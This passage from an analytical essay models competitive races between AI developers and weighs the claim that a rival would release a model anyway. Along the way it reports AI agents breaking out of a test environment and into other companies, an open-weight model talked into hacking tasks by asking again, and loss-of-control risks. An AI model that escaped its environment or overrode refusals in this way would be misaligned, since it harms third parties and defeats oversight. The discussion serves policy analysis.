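The formula doesn't include the harm from losing the race, so fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the greater that harm, the more confident a side must be that the other will pause before it should pause too. Suppose *W* = 1, *D* = 9, *q* = 20%, and each side has even odds of winning if both build. If the harm from losing is 1, a side should pause if it is 44% sure the other will. If the harm is 5, it needs to be 71% sure.

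A bigger difficulty is that each firm uses its own estimate of *q*. A firm that puts the risk at 2% sees a prisoner's dilemma and builds whatever its rival does. A rival that puts it at 20% would gladly pause if the first firm did, but it knows the first firm won't, so one low estimate is enough to make both build.

### What it costs to stand still

The 4 and the 3 in the tables are made up, but there is now good data on how fast business moves between developers. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked every model version sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly all the major developers. After its launch period, the median frontier version lost half its share of revenue in twelve weeks and three quarters in twenty. After a year, it had about 4% of that share left. Newer versions from other firms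 took around four fifths of the lost share, while price competition accounted for almost none of the loss.

That strongly supports the premise that holding back loses revenue, but revenue may fall less than share does, because the market grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year. At that pace the market grows by almost 80% in twelve weeks, so a version whose share halved would still bring in about 90% of its earlier revenue. A firm that sat out one quarter would fall behind its rivals but would not go broke. However, OpenRouter has grown faster than the big developers' total revenue. At their rate of growth, a version's revenue falls by 67% to 78% in a year.

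OpenRouter's customers are also the most willing to leave, and big companies with negotiated contracts move more slowly. The speed of switching depends even more on the type of work. A frontier version's share of programming use halves in nine weeks, while its share of role-play takes seven months to halve and its share of translation doesn't fall at all. Holding back a better programming model is therefore expensive, which is a problem for restraint because programming skill is closely related to skill at finding software flaws.

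### Cutting corners to finish first

In the analysis so far, each firm has had only two choices, but developers can also decide how carefully to build or release their systems. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of that choice.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 in a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind whose AI works, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

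Consider first a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own. If it trims its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of an equally careful rival is worth *se*. The cost is *ε* more risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen 1/*n* of the time. These balance at

*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams make things worse because each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, while cutting a corner buys just as much extra chance of winning.

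The danger rises further when teams know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and when everyone's capability is public, the leader has to consider what the runner-up might do. Suppose enmity is 1, so that losing is worth nothing to a team, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could overtake it with a level just under 0.3 and have almost a 30% chance of success. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, so that the runner-up would have to abandon precautions completely to win. The leader then wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

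Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. It is usually lower when each team knows only its own capability than when all teams know everyone's, but the reverse is true when enmity is low and capability matters little. Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

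These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has a single race with a single winner, and precautions trade off one for one against capability, whereas real developers overtake each other every few months. But in the model, every team loses everything it could have won if there is a disaster, and teams still cut corners. Firms can therefore race even when the harm doesn't fall only on outsiders, so making them bear the harm helps but doesn't by itself end a race.

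The finding about information conflicts with the stag hunt, where knowing more about rivals made restraint easier. Firms need to know that their rivals are holding back, but learning exactly how close those rivals are in capability can make them less careful. An agreement would work best if it showed whether firms were complying and revealed as little as possible about how capable their models were.

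### Racing for a prize with negative value

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the chance of what they call doom.

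In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share of those resources goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for a firm only if the market is below a critical size, but firms still race above that size, where the expected payoff is negative.

An example with invented numbers shows why firms that all prefer restraint may still race. Suppose winning is worth 100, doom is worth −200 to every firm, and the chance of doom is 40%. AGI is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 even to the winner, so every firm would be better off if nobody built it. But if a rival is going to build it regardless, a firm that stays out faces the same chance of doom with no chance of winning, so its expected value is −80. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, its expected value is 0.5 × 60 −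 80 = −50, so it joins.

The weak spot in this reasoning is that a second racer makes the race more dangerous. If joining raises the chance of doom to 45%, the firm expects a payoff of −62.5 and still joins, but above 52% it should stay out. A firm that says it may as well take part is therefore claiming that its own presence adds little to the danger, and it has a strong incentive to underestimate how much it adds.

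One of the more hopeful results is that a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to caution. In the prisoner's dilemma, one firm's promise to hold back doesn't change its rival's best choice. In this model, each firm chooses *how much* to spend on speed, and that spending brings less benefit when its rival isn't pushing. A rival that also wants to avoid disaster can then spend more on safety. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, took nearly the opposite view in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause. He said unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if other labs kept advancing, according to *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026). The two views differ over whether rivals would respond. Rivals are more likely to respond if they fear the same disaster and believe the promise, but a promise is hard to believe if the company can revise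 it when it falls behind.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they also make it more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. With few competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety, so a cap on computing power could backfire. A cap looks better in a crowded market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that mergers can sometimes help, though fewer sellers would presumably charge more for their models. Another option is a publicly funded project that puts safety ahead of speed, which could also make private firms more cautious.

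In an article published by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may call for regulation out of self-interest, because shared rules relieve the pressure to keep up. That would explain why a company might support a slowdown it won't start alone.

### Building a model and releasing it

Both of these models describe races to build something, and a firm can win such a race without selling anything. Holding back a finished AI model may speed up development because it frees chips for research, although the lost revenue eventually hurts. An agreement about release dates wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into other companies, since that happened during testing.

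A firm can see on the same day that its rival has started selling a new model, but it may not learn about an internal one for months. Restraint over releases is therefore easier to check than restraint over development, but delaying releases could undermine restraint over development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that a longer lag between building and deploying makes it more tempting to cheat on a joint slowdown, because the cheater can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

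Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when two firms choose to release models that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its model now or test it privately and decide later. An early release shows everyone whether the model is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. The first firm to release wins a larger share of the market. Developers build their models in similar ways, so if one model is safe, the other probably is too.

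Three outcomes are possible, depending on how likely the models are to be unsafe:

- At fairly low risk, both firms may release early although their joint profit would be higher if they waited. A strong first-mover advantage makes this more likely, and so does similarity between the models, because being first is worth more when the rival's model will also turn out to be sellable.
- At higher risk, a firm may prefer to let its rival go first and watch what happens. Then there is *less* early release than would maximise their joint profit.
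- At very high risk, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or cooperate.

The early-release case sometimes has a second equilibrium in which both firms wait, as in the stag hunt. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".

So competition does not always push firms to release. It does the most damage when the danger looks modest, and a firm that expects heavy liability for a disaster may hold back without any agreement. This result depends on that liability and on the firm being able to withdraw the model, so it doesn't cover open-weight releases.

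They also calculate how much liability would align a single firm's interests with society's. The ratio of the harm the firm doesn't pay for to the harm it does should equal the ratio of users' gains to the firm's profit. In the earlier example, a release earned the developer 100, gave users 150 and caused outsiders 400 in harm. The ratio is 1.5, so the firm should pay 160 of the 400. It would then lose 60 by releasing, so it would hold back. Making firms pay for all the harm in every case would block some releases that benefit society, because users keep much of the benefit. If the same release caused only 200 in harm, it would be worth 50 to society, but a firm charged the full 200 would not release it. Even the right level of liability would not stop the race between two firms. Stopping it would take a smaller first-mover advantage or direct regulation.

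In a preliminary paper, Qi lets firms choose any release date and reaches a gloomier conclusion. An AI model improves with time, at a slowing rate, and the first firm to release takes more than half the market. Each firm would like to wait but fears being beaten, so both move earlier. Suppose a model closes the gap to its best possible quality at a rate of 100% a year, and firms discount future profit at 10% a year. A firm with no rival would release after 2.4 years. If the first mover gets 60% of the market, the release comes in under nine months by Qi's formula, with the model at about half its full quality. If the first mover gets 75%, the release comes after just over three months.

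This result depends heavily on the assumption that harm falls as an AI model's quality rises, and that a fully developed one causes none. The assumption fits malfunctions such as bad medical advice, but not misuse, because a better model is more useful to a criminal. Waiting to release a model that could be misused helps only if safeguards improve or potential victims prepare.

The same paper finds that a mandatory waiting period would backfire, because firms would declare their models finished earlier to secure their place in the queue. This follows only if work on a model stops once the firm declares it finished. If developers could keep improving safeguards during the wait, or software companies could use it to repair flaws, a delay might do a lot of good. Qi favours a minimum quality standard instead, which can in principle produce the ideal release date if a regulator can work out what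 the standard should be.

### People and language models play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play an online race game for money. The game derives from *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical model of companies that either follow safety precautions or ignore them. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished. They played in pairs, and each player acted as a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round.

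Playing Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and playing Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending before each further round. The company in front at the end won 100 points, split equally in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

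In a race of nine rounds with the maximum risk at 60%, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe expect about 27 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against an always-Safe rival wins the whole prize at a risk of under 7% and expects 103 points, which makes even a small deviation very tempting. With the maximum risk at 10%, there is hardly a dilemma, because two players who always choose Unsafe expect 61 points each, slightly more than two who always choose Safe.

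The experiment didn't support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. Players took as many risks when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks didn't predict how they played. The researchers added the 10% group later and found a difference, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. Unsafe play rose with the risk according to a figure caption, but fell according to the discussion.

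The rival's last move did predict Unsafe play. Players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the difference was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Both findings, on the rival's last move and on being behind, came from exploring the data afterwards.

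People in a stag hunt would copy a rival's last move, so this copying is mild evidence that trust matters. The experiment can't show that competition causes risk-taking, because every player had a competitor. It also left out harm to anyone other than the players. The players were members of the public, 44% of them from South Africa, and they risked small sums rather than a company.

Language models play the same game quite differently from one another. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models each play against copies of themselves and compared the first five rounds with the human data.

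| Player | Share of Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. That is close to the best policy for a player facing its own copy. Other models behaved very differently, although they faced the same payoffs. In races with three to five players, two small OpenAI models didn't become steadily less safe as rivals were added, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is weak evidence about the effect of competition.

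Telling a model that its company's executive liked risk, instead of disliking it, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, so these numbers don't measure the models' own attitudes to safety. Some models may also be unable to follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Neither experiment is strong evidence of how a company's board would decide, but they show that the same payoffs can lead to very different amounts of risk-taking.

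### When competition makes firms spend more on safety

Competition can also have the opposite effect. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot misinforms a customer about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers reputational damage or penalties. Both the developer and the agencies can spend money to make such mistakes rarer.

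The agencies generally spend *more* on safety than would maximise their joint profit. Suppose $30,000 of safety training saves an agency $15,000 in compensation and wins it $20,000 of business from its competitor. An agency that pays for the training gains $5,000 if its competitor doesn't. If both pay, neither wins business from the other, and each is $15,000 worse off than if neither had paid. This is a prisoner's dilemma again, but this time customers benefit from the outcome that hurts the firms.

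It works because the agency bears the cost of its own accidents and a safer chatbot makes it more competitive. The invoice fraud described earlier is different because its victims aren't the developer's customers, and a filter that stops the fraud may also irritate paying users by refusing some harmless requests. Competition therefore encourages safety measures that benefit buyers but can discourage those that protect other people. Tsoy's result covers only lower-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so it doesn't contradict the models of disaster above.

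The developer, a role that a company like Anthropic or OpenAI would fill, may spend too little even on preventing these ordinary errors. Its safety work helps every agency, but it has to bargain with each one over fees and recovers only part of what the work is worth. In this model, a legal minimum level of safety for the developer or the agencies raises spending on safety. A very strict minimum cuts profits and could slow the adoption of AI or drive the developer out of the market.

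## The claim that a rival will release it anyway

A developer criticized for releasing a model can reply that a rival would soon have released one just as capable. The strength of this defense depends on replaceability, the degree to which a rival would supply the same capability if the developer did not. Estimating replaceability requires knowing how soon a rival would release its model, how much of the use that model would take over, and whether its safeguards would be weaker.

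Suppose broad access to a model does 100 units of harm a month, or 1,200 in the first year. If the firm holds the model back, a rival releases an equally capable one after four months and picks up 80% of the use. The other 20% never happens, because some people don't hear of the rival's model or don't bother with it. The year's harm is then eight months at 80 units, or 640. Holding back avoids 560 units, almost half the total, even though the rival is fast and picks up most of the use.

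In general,

harm avoided = *H* × [*L* + (1 − *rk*)(*T* − *L*)]

where *H* is the monthly harm from the firm's own release, *L* the number of months before the rival arrives, *T* the number of months counted and *r* the share of use the rival takes over. The last term, *k*, is the harm each use does on the rival's model compared with the firm's, so weaker safeguards mean a *k* above 1.

| Rival arrives after | Share of use taken over | Harm per use on the rival's model | Harm avoided in a year |
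|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 80% | the same | 560 |
| 4 months | 100% | the same | 400 |
| 7 months | 80% | the same | 800 |
| half a month | 80% | the same | 280 |
| 4 months | 80% | 1.5 times | 240 |
| half a month | 80% | 1.5 times | −180 |

Holding back makes no difference, whatever the period, only if the rival arrives at once and *rk* equals 1. In the bottom row, holding back all year does net harm because people spend nearly the whole year using a more dangerous model. The firm in that row would do better to wait until the rival arrives and then release its own safer model than to release now or hold back all year. Waiting until then avoids 50 units and adds none.

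### How soon a rival arrives

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why rivals keep arriving and why the leaders usually stay ahead. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the cost of training a model to a given level falls. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As a result, more people can afford any given capability (the "access effect"), and everyone gets a better model for the same money (the "performance effect").

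If the cost of a given capability falls to a third each year, a follower that spends a third as much as the leader can match today's best model in a year, and one that spends a ninth as much can match it in two. By then the leader has used the same improvements to build a better model, so the time gap stays about the same. The gap shrinks if models reach a point where extra performance is no longer useful, and it grows if the leaders raise their spending faster than everyone else, which Pilz and colleagues say they have done, or if they keep their best methods secret. Their conceptual model doesn't predict how long the gap is.

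The big closed developers can release similarly capable models within days of each other. On the index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex 155.9, and both came out on 5 February 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 156.6. The differences are far smaller than the margins of error. Most customers could replace one of these firms almost fully with another, but these rivals also run filters and can cut off abusers.

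Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and anyone can remove their safeguards. Several groups measured this lag in 2026. For each day from January to late May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, used a different index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and counted the days since a closed model first reached the same score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests, as did the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI also published a separate estimate for hacking in *Open-weight models*.

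| Measured by | Skill | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | about 8 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3, July | 95 days |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | 64 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, December | 175 days |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June | 4 to 7 months |
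| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October | 6 to 7 months |

*Raschka's figures are for the day each model's weights became public. All the models are Chinese except Ergo.*

Epoch AI's four-month figure comes from a lenient test, which counts an open-weight model as caught up once nobody can be confident that it is worse. If the model has to score higher, the average lag is six months. Epoch AI also thinks its figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and because the leading companies don't always release their best models. The second reason matters here because a firm deciding whether to release has a finished model that nobody outside has seen, so its real lead may be longer than comparisons of public models show.

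The lag also varies by skill, and the premise about rivals depends on the lag in whatever skill makes the model dangerous. The clearest example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the next day, reported that Kimi had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, and that it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text while costing 40% less.

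A week later the two government institutes published their results on hacking in UK AISI / CAISI (2026). They asked Kimi to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it was not harmless. But a firm that had released a dangerous hacking model that July, on the grounds that China had already caught up, would have been wrong.

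The lag is four to seven months in the two hacking estimates in the table. In the example, holding back therefore avoids 560 to 800 of the 1,200 units, if the open-weight model is the replacement that matters.

#### When a release brings the rival forward

The formula treats the rival's arrival date as fixed, but a release can bring that date forward because rivals can train their own models on the released model's answers, which is called distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science advisor, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's technology. If holding back would push the rival's arrival from four months to six, it avoids 720 units in the example instead of 560.

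Epoch AI's data is at least consistent with some copying. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi used less than a tenth of the training computation, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. The computation needed to match a given model falls to a third each year, so a developer using as little as Kimi did should need more than two years to catch up. Distillation could explain the difference, but so could faster progress in training methods or tuning the model to do well on public tests.

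### Who switches, and to what

The 80% in the example is a fair guess for programmers, judging by how OpenRouter's customers moved to other firms' newer models. People with bad intentions may be more willing to switch, since they have more to gain from a model that doesn't refuse.

Open-weight models refuse very little. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got it to comply by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The replacement can also be much cheaper. At list prices, a long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far into the network. For crimes committed in bulk, like the invoice fraud described earlier, a price difference that large could raise *k* well above 1.

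Releasing early to keep people away from a rival's worse product works for ordinary users but not for criminals, who will pick the model with the weakest safeguards whether or not a careful firm also sells one. Once such a model exists, the careful firm's release adds little misuse and prevents little. Holding back therefore avoids roughly the misuse that would have happened before the rival arrived, which is 400 units in the example.

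In the joint tests of Kimi, the American models ran with their safeguards off, to measure the most they could do. Criminals who buy access get the filtered versions, so an open-weight model that is six months behind may already be more useful to them than the newest closed model. In October Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes whose code was public, but which users had not yet received, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The case for holding back is strongest for publishing weights, weaker for a closed model whose filters are easy to get around, and weakest for a well-guarded closed model.

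Open-weight models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face, which hosts such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July.

### Rival clauses in company policy

According to GovAI, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and at least six of them compared their own risk with that of their competitors. Those six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

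Under the clause in its May 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to act. Its first policy, in 2023, was much stricter, allowing Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the authorities.

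OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, set more conditions. OpenAI had to confirm rigorously that the rival lacked comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and still "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer". The last condition limits how far one firm can lower its safeguards, but it doesn't prevent a large decline across the industry. Suppose five firms have safeguards worth 80 on a scale of 100 and one drops to 20. The other four could all drop to 21 and still be more protective than the first.

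Google DeepMind's wording was vaguer. It said some of its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". In an earlier version, the company had said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September 2025.

Meta's definition of a dangerous model considered whether the model was replaceable. A model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would meet the definition.

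### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic used to make a firmer promise than any of these clauses. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this commitment with two lists of measures. The company plans to carry out the first list whatever others do. It recommends the second, more ambitious list for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following it alone.

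The stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

The remaining promises to delay cover "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

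- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

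Neither promise applies when a competitor with weak protections has a highly capable model or soon will. This is the situation in which firms are said to be unable to hold back alone. The first promise makes sense in the example, because a firm with a four-month lead could still avoid 400 of the 560 units by waiting only while it is ahead. But the promise requires clear evidence that nobody else is close, and Anthropic will seldom have that when three companies can release equally good models within two weeks.

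The revision also made it harder for Anthropic to use the rival argument without explaining itself publicly. If Anthropic thinks the industry's risk is high and partly justifies going ahead by pointing to the risks competitors pose, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to get regulators to act. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must both approve. Anthropic no longer promises to hold back alone, but in April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

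Competition was only one of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for replacing its old policy. It also said that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but the results don't establish that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials are slow, and by the time one finishes there is a better model. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the protections the old policy would have required may be impossible for one company to put in place alone. RAND, a research institute, considers the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

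The same announcement contains evidence that rivals' behaviour is not fixed. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own, at what it calls reasonable cost. Within months of its first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later added filters for biological weapons like Anthropic's. In terms of the formula, one firm's restraint may have lowered everyone else's *k*. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence, and the other companies may already have been planning frameworks, but the order of events is consistent with rivals responding to one firm's restraint.

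Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that openly dropping a commitment was better than silently breaking it later, particularly just before a release. That is a good defence of Anthropic's candour, but it doesn't show that Anthropic couldn't have kept the commitment.

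### Why lower safeguards may raise total risk

The clauses rest on the factual claim that if a rival already offers the same capability with weaker safeguards, a company adds little to the world's risk by lowering its own. GovAI's brief identifies three things a company would have to establish to support this claim, and finds that each is difficult to establish.

A firm making this claim would have to know that the rival's model has passed the dangerous threshold. Companies struggle to determine this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not determined whether the model needed them. A rival's publicity may also exaggerate what its model can do.

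A firm that uses this claim to justify a release would have to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and others don't show in a model's behaviour. Two quite different methods can also work equally well.

The company would also have to show that total risk would stay about the same after the change. A company with an independent 80% chance of being right on each point has only a 51% chance of being right on all three. The errors are also unlikely to be random. A company under commercial pressure will more easily believe that its rival's model is dangerous and badly guarded, because that belief saves it money.

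For misuse, GovAI lists conditions that would have to hold for total risk to stay constant:

- **Awareness.** Bad actors have to know about the rival's dangerous model. A terrorist may simply use the most famous model, and if its maker lowers the safeguards, the terrorist gets help that they would not have found elsewhere.
- **Low switching costs.** They have to be able to move to the rival's model easily. This is probably true in most cases, but running an open-weight model takes hardware and some skill.
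- **No complementarity.** Having both models must be no more useful to them than having one. GovAI thinks this is unlikely, because models have different strengths and an attacker can use each for the part of the job it does best.

The test results from 2026 weaken the awareness objection, at least for hacking, because government institutes now publish which open-weight models are best at it. The point about complementarity has held up better, since closed models are still well ahead on the hardest steps of an attack.

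Accidents are different because they happen to a model's own users. Suppose a chatbot with weak safeguards causes 3 serious incidents a year per million users, such as encouraging a suicide, and one with strong safeguards causes 1. A rival with weak safeguards has 10 million users and a careful firm has 40 million. Together they cause 30 + 40 = 70 incidents a year. If the careful firm copies its rival, the total rises to 150, and all 80 extra incidents happen to the careful firm's users, whom the rival's weak safeguards did not affect.

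The careful firm might object that its safeguards annoy people and drive them to the rival. If 10 million users left, the total would rise from 70 incidents to 90, still far fewer than the 150 that would result from copying the rival. As long as anyone stays, copying the rival does more harm than keeping the safeguards. Loosening them partway can be justified if the rival is much worse. If the rival caused 5 incidents per million users, the firm would do less harm by loosening its safeguards to allow 3 per million, provided that kept more than half its users from leaving. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival fits that case, but Anthropic's 2025 clause had no such condition.

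The risk of losing control of an AI system also grows with the number of badly guarded models. Two models that each have a 1% chance of causing a loss of control pose roughly twice the risk of one, and GovAI adds that several escaped systems might make each other worse.

GovAI also doubts that other industries would accept this reasoning. An airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Biology has a closer precedent, since one more laboratory working with a virus that many others already study may add little risk, but those laboratories work under strict oversight.

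### The Pentagon contract

When the US government cut off Anthropic in February 2026, as described earlier, OpenAI reached its own deal within hours. This shows how quickly a rival can step in, but it is less clear whether OpenAI took over the uses that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics pointed out that its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans, according to Axios. If OpenAI's limits hold in practice, the government still did not get everything it had wanted from Anthropic; otherwise, Anthropic's refusal only changed which company the government paid.

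The case is also unusual because one very large customer was looking for a substitute. Most people who might misuse a model are scattered, and rival companies' sales teams don't pursue them. Refusing had a commercial benefit too, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days.

### Whether replaceability is an excuse

Someone who judges an action only by the difference it makes would hold the firm in the first example responsible for 560 units of harm and excuse it for the other 640. Many people and some courts reject this view of responsibility.

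GovAI gives the example of a worker who spends a career at five companies' asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even if it had provided protection, because the other four exposures would have remained. If that excused one company it would excuse all five, and nobody would be responsible. Some jurisdictions therefore hold all five liable. The reasoning works just as well as a moral argument, but GovAI raises it as a legal risk for AI companies that weaken their safeguards after a rival does, particularly since they can't claim the danger was unforeseeable when they once had safeguards against it.

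The excuse is weaker still when the rival hasn't released yet. The other mines did expose the worker, whereas a rival's future release is a forecast, made by a company that profits from believing it. Such forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two firms finish equally dangerous models on the same day, and the next competitor is four months behind. Each firm expects the other to release, so each correctly concludes that holding back alone would achieve little. Together they could avoid 560 units. Even someone who cares only about results should therefore consider what the two firms could do jointly.

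The best reply on behalf of the companies is that protecting workers cost the asbestos mines only money, while an AI developer that drops out also loses influence. Anthropic's revised policy relies on this argument. If the industry's models did 10,000 units of harm a year and one firm could prevent 560 of them by holding back, it would do more good by staying in and cutting the total by more than 5.6%. A reduction of that size isn't absurd, given how quickly other companies followed Anthropic's first policy.

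But the reply justifies continued development better than it justifies releasing any particular model. A firm that delays a finished model by four months keeps its researchers and can still talk to governments. It loses revenue, which could eventually reduce its influence, but one delay is far less drastic than dropping out. The firm's influence also has to change something. If a developer keeps its place by moving as fast as its least careful rival, with safeguards no better, outsiders have no reason to prefer that it stayed.

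## How small capability steps change the decision

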